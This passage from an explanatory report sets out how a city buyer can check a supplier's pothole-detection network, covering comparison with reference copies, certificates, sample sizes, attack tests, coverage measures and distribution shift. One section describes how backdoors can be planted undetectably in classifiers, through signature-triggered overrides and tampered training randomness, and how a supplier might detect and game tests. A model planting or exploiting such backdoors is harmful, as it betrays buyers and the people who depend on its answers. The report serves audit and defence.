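Suppose the supplier keeps the network in its data centre and the lorries only upload photographs. The city then has no file to hash, but it can send the same photographs to the service and to a reference copy, perhaps one held by the laboratory, and count how often the labels differ.

Requiring identical answers would often be too strict. *DiFR* (2025) notes that special software can make results exactly repeatable if the model, program and device stay the same. It predicts that statistical checks will still be needed where providers use different hardware and software, because a check must then tolerate harmless numerical differences.

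If rounding alone changed 0.5% of labels and a cheaper substitute changed 6%, the city would expect one difference in 200 photographs from the right network and 12 from the substitute. Raising an alarm at five or more differences would give it about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and about a 0.6% chance of missing the substitute.

A close variant is much harder to detect. If the supplier used a slightly more compressed network that changed 0.7% of labels, the city would need about 16,000 photographs to distinguish it from the original with a 5% risk of each kind of error. The test is more sensitive if the service returns scores and not just labels. It works only if the supplier can't recognise the test photographs and send only those to the certified network, so the city should mix them with ordinary uploads at irregular times.

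A pass applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. The supplier can retrain the network the following week and keep the same product name and web address. Even an update that raises accuracy on 10,000 photographs from 96.0% to 96.4% might correct 140 errors and introduce 100 new ones, and none of the old proofs would apply to the new weights. A change of driver or compiler can also alter results, even if the weights stay the same.

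If the city has a reference copy and uses 200 new photographs each week, the test above should raise about one false alarm in five years. If it has no copy, it can record the service's scores on a fixed set of photographs when it accepts the system, then run the same set again later. For networks inside the lorries, it can compare the hashes after every software update, as long as it knows when each update happens.

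### What should a certificate record?

A certificate should identify the tested system precisely enough that someone else could rebuild it. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), fixing the batch shape alone doesn't guarantee the same result, because precision, scheduling and software versions can also change it. *EigenAI* (2026) notes that GPU generations round slightly differently, and that common software's settings for repeatable results cover only some operations.

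| Part of the system | What the certificate should record |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the certified and delivered files, and every conversion between them |
| Number format | Precision of the weights and the calculations; the quantisation method, and whether its scale is fixed or recalculated for each batch |
| Preprocessing | Image decoder, cropping, resizing method, colour order and scaling; for text, the padding |
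| Batch | How many inputs the system processes together |
| Software | Versions and settings of the inference program, compiler, maths libraries and driver |
| Hardware | The exact chip, and how many of them |
| Output | The threshold and any later step, such as the vote in randomised smoothing |

Many suppliers package their software in a container, a single file that holds the program and most of its libraries. One hash of the container covers much of the software row, but not the driver or the chip.

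### The comparison run

The city can start by running the supplier's 460 proved photographs, unaltered, through the computer in a lorry. Each proof covers the original photograph as well as its altered versions, so if the lorry's system labels any of the originals differently from its proof, that proof doesn't hold for the delivered system. The test takes minutes and requires no knowledge of verifiers. Even if all 460 labels match, the system could still label some altered versions differently from the proofs.

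Next, the city can run 3,000 of its own photographs through both the lorry's system and the certified version on a workstation. It should first feed both networks the same prepared 224 by 224 pictures, so that any difference comes from the arithmetic. Then it should repeat the run with the original camera files to test the preprocessing as well. If the supplier won't hand over the certified version, the laboratory can run it on the same photographs and send back the scores.

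The city needs a large sample. Li and colleagues point out that if 1% of inputs would get a different result, 100 random inputs still have a 37% chance of showing no difference. If 3,000 photographs show no difference, the city can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs would get a different result. It has to fix the number of photographs in advance, or use a method that corrects for stopping early. The photographs also have to be independent, which 3,000 consecutive frames from one street are not.

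If seven labels differ, the disagreement rate is 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09% to 0.48%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a pothole. The city should also look at the seven photographs. In Kasa and colleagues' experiments, numerical differences changed labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, whereas changes to the input also affected confident predictions. If all seven scores are close to the threshold, rounding is a plausible explanation. If the certified version gave an obvious pothole a score of 0.95 and the lorry's system labels it "no defect", the engineers should check the resizing and the colour order first.

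## What can a buyer establish by testing the system itself?

Even if the lorry's system and the certified version agree on every photograph, both could miss the same pothole. To find out how often the lorry's system is wrong, the city has to test it on correctly labelled photographs. The city doesn't need the weights or a verifier for this, but it may need a surprisingly large number of photographs.

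### How many photographs are enough?

Suppose the city worries most about deep potholes and counts a failure whenever the system labels one "no defect". It tests n photographs of deep potholes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This formula gave the 1% margin for the silicone masks. Zero failures in 299 photographs supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and zero failures in 2,995 supports the claim that it is below 0.1%. With 2 failures in 500 photographs, the measured rate is 0.4% but the upper bound is about 1.3%, so the city can't yet claim a rate below 1%.

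Allowing no failures keeps the test small but rejects many good systems. The table shows four tests of the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of them.

| Failures allowed | Photographs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
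| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |

A system ten times better than required still fails the smallest test about one time in four. The city has to choose a row before testing starts, because moving down a row after each failure would give a bad system several chances to pass.

As with the silicone masks, an overall figure can hide one bad condition. Suppose the city distinguishes three road surfaces, dry and wet weather, and daylight and dusk, which makes 12 conditions. Claiming "below 1%" separately for each condition takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 photographs, and claiming "below 0.1%" takes 35,940.

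Even that is not enough, because each claim has a 5% risk of error. A system with a 1% failure rate in every condition has about a 46% chance of passing at least one of the 12 tests by luck. To be 95% confident in all 12 claims together, the city needs 546 photographs per condition, or 6,552 in total.

Finding the photographs may be the hardest part. If one road photograph in 50 shows a deep pothole, the city would have to look through about 180,000 to find 3,588 that do. It could reasonably ask for 12 separate claims about a few dangerous conditions and accept a single figure for the rest.

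These calculations assume that the city draws the photographs at random from those the lorries will take. If the 300 photographs show only 30 potholes from ten angles each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 photographs, which would raise the bound from 1% to nearly 10%.

The labels also have to be correct. If inspectors mislabel 1% of 2,995 photographs, the errors can produce about 30 apparent failures, so the buyer could not confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

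The supplier must not have seen the test photographs, because a network trained on them can memorise the answers without learning to recognise potholes.

### Why attack tests give only an upper bound

Random testing is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. The toy network with two colour values fails at (0.7, 0.3) when each value can move by 0.2. The failing inputs form a triangle in one corner of the allowed square, covering about 1% of its area. A hundred random alterations have a 35% chance of all missing it. In a photograph, a failure might require 100 particular colour values to all lie in the top tenth of their allowed ranges. A random alteration would do this with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

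An attack calculates how the margin changes with each input value, then shifts the input in the direction that lowers the margin. At (0.51, 0.49), the toy network's margin falls if x₁ rises and x₂ falls. Moving both as far as allowed produces the counterexample at (0.7, 0.3).

But if the attack starts at (0.49, 0.51), the margin falls when both values fall. The attack then ends at (0.3, 0.3) with a margin of 0.3, and standard software calculates no direction that would lower the margin further. A supplier who ran only this second attack would report finding no adversarial example, although one exists.

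Attack results can therefore only overstate robustness. For the same network, photographs and limit on the change,

certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under the worst allowed change ≤ accuracy under attack

The invented supplier's network labels 480 of the 500 test photographs correctly, and 445 of those have a proof of robustness. If an attack changes the label on 12 of the other 35, the number labelled both correctly and robustly lies between 445 and 468, or between 89% and 93.6% of the test set. A better attack could reduce the upper limit. A bid that gives both limits is much more informative than one that gives only the upper limit.

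The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) measures resistance to attack as the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when each input can be changed by up to a fixed amount. It lists possible attack methods, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. A supplier could follow the draft using only the single-step attack and get a much better score than it would with a stronger attack.

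*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow slopes, like the attack on the toy network, and a third looks for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's scores. Using several attacks helps because some fail badly on certain networks and because different attacks succeed on different pictures. If two attacks each fool a network on 100 of 500 photographs, and 60 of those photographs are the same, together they fool it on 140.

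The choice of attack can change which bidder wins. In the ImageNet data from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the network that scored six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD beats another by 2.4 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a network's robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built new combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, without adapting the attacks to any one defence. For 29 of the defences, they found the networks less robust than the best known evaluations had shown.

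Some older defences looked strong because they disrupted the slope calculation that attacks use, even though the adversarial examples were still there. When researchers designed attacks for each particular defence, the reported robustness fell sharply. A 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), therefore calls for attacks adapted to the defence, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each search ran long enough. A supplier with a serious attack report should be able to show all three.

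The leaderboard results are still modest. *VanillaBench* reported in July 2026 that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. The 30 ImageNet networks average 73.12% on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack with changes of up to 4 steps. On unaltered pictures, they are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

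The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verifier competition reached a certified accuracy of only about 35% for changes of 8 steps. The 75% figure doesn't come from these networks, so the two figures aren't lower and upper limits for the same network. But they suggest that a buyer has to choose between a network that has survived strong attacks and a less accurate one that comes with proofs.

### What different levels of access allow

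With query access, a tester can send inputs and see outputs, but can't look inside the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, whatever its internal design. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than this.

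Both positions make sense for the pothole system. Query access is enough to measure how often the system misses potholes, which may be the most useful number the city can get. But query access is a much weaker basis for claims about attacks. With the weights, a program can calculate the slope for all 150,528 colour values in one pass back through the network. Without them, measuring the slopes by changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for one attack step on one photograph, or about two hours at 20 queries a second. More efficient attacks need far fewer queries, but they still use less information than the weights provide.

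| Access | What the city can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Measure failure rates and compare the system with a reference copy | How close a photograph is to changing its label |
| Labels and scores | Also run attacks such as Square Attack | Whether a slope-based attack would find more failures |
| Weights | Also run slope-based attacks and verifiers, and compare hashes | How the supplier trained the network |
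| Training records | Check for test photographs in the training data, and look at earlier test runs | Whether the records are complete and true |

Training records can explain a suspiciously good result. If they show that the supplier trained the network on photographs from the same streets the month before, the city knows that its test set wasn't new to the network. The records also show whether the supplier started from a downloaded network. But they can't replace a test, because a supplier can train carefully and still produce a network that fails on wet cobblestones.

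If the city has to choose, it should insist on query access with scores for itself and on access to the weights for a laboratory under terms set in the contract.

### Tests that the supplier can prepare for

The results of query tests may not match a system's behaviour in practice if the system can recognise the test, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the match as guaranteed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The test measurements were accurate but didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road. A buyer testing a remote pothole service therefore has another reason to mix the test photographs with ordinary uploads.

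A supplier can also overfit to a test without cheating. Suppose ten versions of a network all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each is tested on 299 new photographs with no failures allowed. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the supplier submits only that version's report, every number in it is true, but the report supports the claim "below 1%" far less than it seems to.

Public attack tests have a similar weakness. AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but they let developers adjust a defence until it scores well against exactly those attacks. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although the new attacks may simply have been stronger.

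The city can protect its test by keeping the photographs secret and limiting the number of attempts. If the system fails, the supplier will reasonably want to see the photographs the system got wrong. The city can hand them over, but it then needs new ones for the next attempt. Replacing photographs over several rounds becomes expensive, so it makes sense to have a small practice set to share freely and a larger set that only the city or its laboratory sees.

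### Weaknesses that no efficient test finds

Testing the system on secret photographs doesn't help if the supplier has hidden a weakness that almost no photograph would reveal. One such weakness is a backdoor, which lets someone with a secret key change the system's answer by changing the input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor this way under standard cryptographic assumptions.

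In one example, a bank buys a network that approves loans. The network does well on the bank's test data. But the supplier can turn any refusal into an approval by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

The first method for planting a backdoor works with any classifier and uses a digital signature. The supplier adds a small program that treats most of the input as a message and the least important digits as a signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the network's answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures. If only one 256-bit signature is valid for each message, a random input triggers the backdoor with a probability of about one in 10⁷⁷, so a buyer could not realistically test enough photographs to find it.

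The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. If they do exist, a tester with query access can't find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. However, this method isn't designed to hide the added program from someone who examines the network itself.

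Their second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. The supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The method covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random. One version assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers, are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many dimensions in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

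A pothole network has many trained layers, so this second result doesn't apply to it directly. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the lattice version has a further limit, because people without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. An ordinary attack test might therefore show that such a network is fragile.

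But the theory has moved closer to real products. Bogdanov and colleagues extended it to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims that backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers can be made undetectable, also under the sparse PCA assumption.

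If a sound verifier proves that a photograph keeps its label under every change up to e, even a backdoor cannot change the label within that limit. The difficulty is getting the proof. When e is large enough to include changes that trigger the backdoor, no such proof exists for the backdoored networks. A fast verifier that regularly succeeded on honest networks of the type in the 2022 paper would therefore distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which, by the theorem, no efficient program can do. So for changes of that size, a fast verifier has to return "inconclusive" for nearly all the honest networks too.

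A road contractor who wants the system to overlook a pothole would have to control fine details of a picture that the city's own camera takes, compresses and shrinks. That is difficult, although the signature method can be made to tolerate some distortion. A system that reads forms or pictures uploaded by applicants is a much easier target, because applicants control the input and may gain a lot from the answer. For such a system, who trained the network matters at least as much as any test result.

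A buyer has a better chance against outsiders who can tamper only with the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the secret trigger, because training a network to recognise the trigger from such examples is itself a way of learning it. In tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover a supplier who alters the weights or the random numbers directly.

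### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a few sums that an attacker chose. To calculate 47 + 25 safely, the buyer picks a random number, say 38. The program calculates 47 + 38 = 85 and 25 − 38 = −13, which counts as 87 (100 − 13). It then adds 85 and 87 to get 172 and keeps 72, the right answer. The buyer repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who corrupted only the sum 47 + 25 gains nothing, because the buyer asks for random sums instead.

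The same idea works for a model when the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as a straight-line formula. The buyer queries the model at two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extrapolates from the two answers to that input, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. This needs only query access, but the model must be accurate on most inputs, which the buyer can check with an ordinary random test.

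The method loses precision, and the loss grows with the number of input values. For a formula that estimates a building's heating costs from five measurements, the basic method guarantees an answer within €100 only if the model is within €1 on most inputs, a factor of 100. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor is about three million. The method can't protect the lorries in any case, because whether a photograph shows a pothole isn't a straight-line function of its colour values.

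The 2022 paper suggested a more general remedy, randomised smoothing. The vote over noisy copies of an input gives a stable answer if the change that triggers the backdoor is much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the labels of a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input, so the vote there would be stable but wrong.

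Further training on the city's own photographs isn't a dependable remedy either. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. The city could also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. That might work if the city hired the supplier only for its computers, but it helps little when the supplier also designs the training, as most do.

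### Public test tools and facilities

A city doesn't have to write all of its test software. The US defence department funds a set of tools under the name Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes them as interoperable tools for testing AI models. Several address problems that the pothole test would raise:

| Problem | Tool | What it does |
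|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | RealLabel | Uses a model's outputs to flag labels that may be wrong |
| Duplicates and unusable pictures | DataEval | Finds duplicates, outliers and other poor data |
| New conditions | DataEval | Finds statistical differences between training data and data from operation |
| Realistic disturbances | Natural Robustness Toolkit | Generates alterations like those a system meets in operation |
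| Deliberate attacks | HEART | Measures performance under attack |

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation from the department's AI office (CDAO), lists RealLabel and describes RAVEN, a platform for organisations without their own test infrastructure. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes DataEval and the Natural Robustness Toolkit. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, HEART extends an open-source IBM toolbox to defence uses such as drones and surveillance.

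Buyers still need an engineer who understands the tools' limits. RealLabel, for example, can flag a photograph when the network's output differs from the inspector's label, but not when both missed the same pothole. If the city corrects only the flagged labels, the network will look better than it is. Inspectors should also recheck a random sample of the photographs that the tool didn't flag.

A European city can seek help from a test site. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* page describes four networks of sites, for farming, health, manufacturing and cities, that test products in realistic conditions before full market use. Their total funding is over €220 million. The network for cities, CitCom.ai, offers access to traffic management platforms and digital twins (computer models of real places), according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation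 Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026).

These facilities mainly serve the companies that develop the technology, though the Swedish research institute RISE says they should also make things easier for public buyers. A supplier that books a test may still decide what to test and which results to show. The city could ask to join the test, bring its own secret photographs and receive the full report directly from the facility. If the supplier has finished its test, the city should at least ask the facility to confirm the version tested, the conditions and the number of attempts.

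## Do test results carry over to local conditions?

A supplier measures performance on one collection of photographs, either at a test facility or in its own laboratory. Suppose the pothole system mislabels 2% of photographs from a dry southern town with smooth asphalt, while the city has rain, cobblestones and different cameras. Whether the 2% error rate carries over to the city depends on what differs between the two places.

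### What can differ

The inputs can change while the correct answers stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a hole in cobblestones is still a pothole, but it may look unlike anything in the supplier's photographs. The city can find out how much this matters only by testing on photographs of holes in cobblestones.

The mix of cases can change too, as it did with asphalt and cobblestones in the old town. Suppose the network mislabels 2% of photographs taken in dry weather and 10% of those taken in rain. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the error rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6%. If the lorries take 80% of their photographs in rain, it rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4%. The city can make this correction without taking new photographs if the bid gives the error rate for each condition and rain affects the photographs similarly in both places.

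The corrected figure is less certain because it relies more heavily on the rain photographs. With 500 photographs of each kind, the 95% margin grows from about 1.5 points either way to about 2.1. If only 50 of the 1,000 test photographs showed rain, the margin would be nearly 7 points, giving the city a range of about 2% to 15%.

The share of photographs that show potholes also affects how many alarms are correct. If a network detects 90% of potholes and raises a false alarm on 5% of photographs of sound road, 95% of its alarms are correct on a test set in which half the photographs show potholes. On streets where one photograph in 50 shows a pothole, 1,000 photographs produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Repair crews would find nothing on nearly three out of four visits, although the detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the test.

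Finally, the correct answer for a given photograph can change. If the supplier counts every hole deeper than 20 mm as a defect and the city repairs only those deeper than 40 mm, a hole 30 mm deep is a defect in the supplier's test set but not in the city's. Reweighting can't correct for this, so the city has to label photographs by its own rules.

A less obvious problem is that a network may rely on a clue that only happens to accompany the right answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous. A pothole network could learn to rely on the yellow paint that road crews spray beside potholes. In a city where the gas company marks its pipes with the same paint,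 it would send crews to undamaged road. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this correlation shift, in which an accidental link from the training data changes or reverses. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), networks coped significantly worse with such links than with the other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together.

### How much worse can the error rate get?

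Even if the city doesn't know which of these changes it faces, probability theory sets a limit. The total variation distance between two sources of labelled photographs is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has under the two sources. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The network mislabels this photograph" is one such event, so

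local error ≤ test error + total variation distance

With a test error of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the local error can be as high as 12%. At that distance, the two sources overlap by 90%, and the overlap contributes at most 2 points of error. The remaining 10% adds up to 10 points if the network is wrong on all of it.

The bound is safe but often very loose. If only the proportions of dry and rain photographs differ, the distance between the even mix and the 80% mix is 0.3. The error rate actually rises from 6% to 8.4%, but the bound would allow it to reach 36%.

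A bigger problem is that nobody can reliably measure this distance for photographs. The number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits, so the test set and a local sample will almost never share a single picture. Counting shared pictures would therefore give a distance of 1 even for two samples from the same street.

A tester can instead train a program to tell the two sets apart. If the program correctly identifies the source of 70% of new photographs, with equal numbers from each source, the distance is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, apart from sampling error. But the city needs a maximum distance, which this method can't provide. If the program does no better than chance, the sets may still differ in ways it failed to detect.

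A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate either. If the lorries' cameras print the time in a corner of every picture and no test photograph has a time stamp, the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even though the time stamp may have no effect on the labels.

Tighter certificates need stronger assumptions. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which the test photographs would have to change to become the local ones. The certificate applies to a network that adds random noise to its inputs, as in randomised smoothing:

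local accuracy ≥ test accuracy − ψ(distance)

Here ψ limits how much the accuracy on noisy copies can fall when the photographs change by a given amount. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an average Euclidean change of 0.1, ψ is about 0.16, so an accuracy of 96% can't fall below 80%. For a change of one grey level in every colour value, ψ is over 0.99, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

The paper also gives certified accuracy under colour shifts, which might help a city that replaces its cameras. These figures wouldn't help much with new streets, because a cobbled lane differs from an asphalt road in more than colour.

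### Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults

A supplier may instead try to show that its test set was thorough. Test coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or of a network's internal states, that a test set exercises.

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. They learn very little about a neural network this way, because the same lines run for almost every photograph. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its processing elements) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

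The toy network with two colour values shows the weakness of this measure. The input (0.6, 0.4) gives h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 1, so with a threshold of zero, this one input activates both neurons and reaches 100% coverage. The network still fails at (0.7, 0.3), which activates the same two neurons.

The neuron coverage percentage also depends on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same six neurons have 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

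Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage finds more faults by modifying two attack programs so that they also searched for images that activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

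Those images were deliberate attacks, so results from them might not apply to ordinary photographs. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested five networks with natural inputs from four datasets. They grouped similar errors so that failures with the same apparent cause counted as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

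A measure called geometric diversity did better in their experiments. A separate image network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the measure is the volume that these lists span. Near-duplicates add almost no volume. The city can calculate this for its own test set without access to the supplier's network, whereas neuron coverage requires that network's internal values.

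More sophisticated coverage measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023, tracks how widely the neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower it. Two tests that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces this to 62.5. The measure's developers proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a supplier can't convert it into a percentage covered.

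The results are no better for text. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. They were better indicators of variety, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 set-ups in one test and 30 of 33 in another. A high coverage figure in a bid may therefore mean the test inputs were varied, but it is weak evidence that the supplier found the faults.

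### Coverage of named conditions

The city will usually learn more from a list of conditions that it can recognise on the street. With two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and two camera models, there are eight combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as "night" and "rain", occurs together in at least one test. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Light | Weather | Camera |
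|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Old |
| 2 | Day | Rain | New |
| 3 | Night | Dry | New |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Old |

The saving grows quickly. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair.

The table leaves out rain at night with the new camera. If the new camera has a wider lens that catches headlights reflected from wet asphalt, the network might fail only in that combination, and the supplier could still report 100% pairwise coverage. The table also omits conditions that nobody listed, such as wet leaves or tram rails. Each row needs enough photographs to estimate an error rate, since one correct answer in the rain would count as coverage but give almost no evidence of how often the network fails in rain.

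Pairwise coverage is still a good way to plan a first round of tests. For the final test, the city should add the combinations of three or more conditions that its road engineers consider dangerous. Many test collections don't combine conditions at all. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests networks that search for people in aerial pictures after disasters, applies artificial disturbances one at a time, but acknowledges that a real flood at night combines several.

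### Does artificial rain predict real rain?

A supplier can add artificial rain to 10,000 photographs in an afternoon, but has to wait for real rain. *FogDrive* (2026), which introduces a simulated driving dataset, describes similar difficulties with real fog: light and traffic change with it, researchers can record its density but not control it, and they usually have no clear picture of the same scene for comparison. Collections of real images in such weather are therefore small. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), one test set for driving in fog contains 101 images. If a classifier labelled 91 of them correctly, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy would be about six percentage points either way.

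Early benchmarks gave some reason to think that the ranking of networks carries over to new conditions. ImageNet-C, from 2019, added 15 kinds of artificial disturbance to 50,000 photographs, while ImageNetV2 used newly collected photographs. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), accuracy fell by roughly 11–14% on these, but the ranking stayed stable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reported a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. If this always held, a buyer could trust the order of the bids but not the accuracy stated in each one.

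More recent results are mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or car. All the networks were trained on the same collection of scenes. The researchers tested them on artificially disturbed pictures and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

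| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial disturbances are a reliable substitute on average. That seems too optimistic for a buyer. Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line prediction explains about 58% of the variation for the average but only 12% for fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Part of the overall agreement may also arise because better networks tend to do better on everything.

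Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the networks rank in the same order in artificial and real rain. Every network could lose 3 points in artificial rain and 20 in real rain, and the correlation would still be 1. The city can therefore use a supplier's score in artificial rain to help choose which bids to test further, but not to confirm that a network meets a 90% minimum on wet streets.

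Making artificial weather look more realistic doesn't ensure that test results carry over to real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match selected features of real photographs, but doesn't check whether the networks' rankings carry over to real weather. *FogDrive* found that standard measures of picture quality didn't predict how well networks detected objects after a program had removed the fog. If a supplier offers "fog removal", the city should ask for the detection results, not the before-and-after pictures.

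Large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data before their final training don't remove the problem either. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, pre-training raised the average accuracy of one image network by about 19 points on datasets with controlled shifts, but by only about 8 points on real-world datasets.

A model that handles one real shift in its data may not handle another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar collections of the same task. One model scored 96.1% on the collection it had trained on, 86.0% on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Once the researchers had subtracted the effect of each model's general ability at the task,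 doing unexpectedly well on one collection sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, with no clear pattern. They studied only one task, but a city that buys a system to sort residents' letters would be wise to test it on letters from several departments.

Robustness to adversarial examples is also poor evidence of robustness to natural shift. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that CIFAR-10 networks without special training keep only 0–10% accuracy under attack, but it found that those with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more accurate on natural shifts. Networks that almost all fail under attack can therefore differ widely in how they handle new conditions. These results don't show whether training against attacks also helps with rain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that most work on attacks assumes small, bounded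 changes, and that researchers in that field have not studied natural variation thoroughly. A supplier who presents an attack score as evidence of performance in rain should also have to provide results from real rain.

### Equal scores can hide different networks

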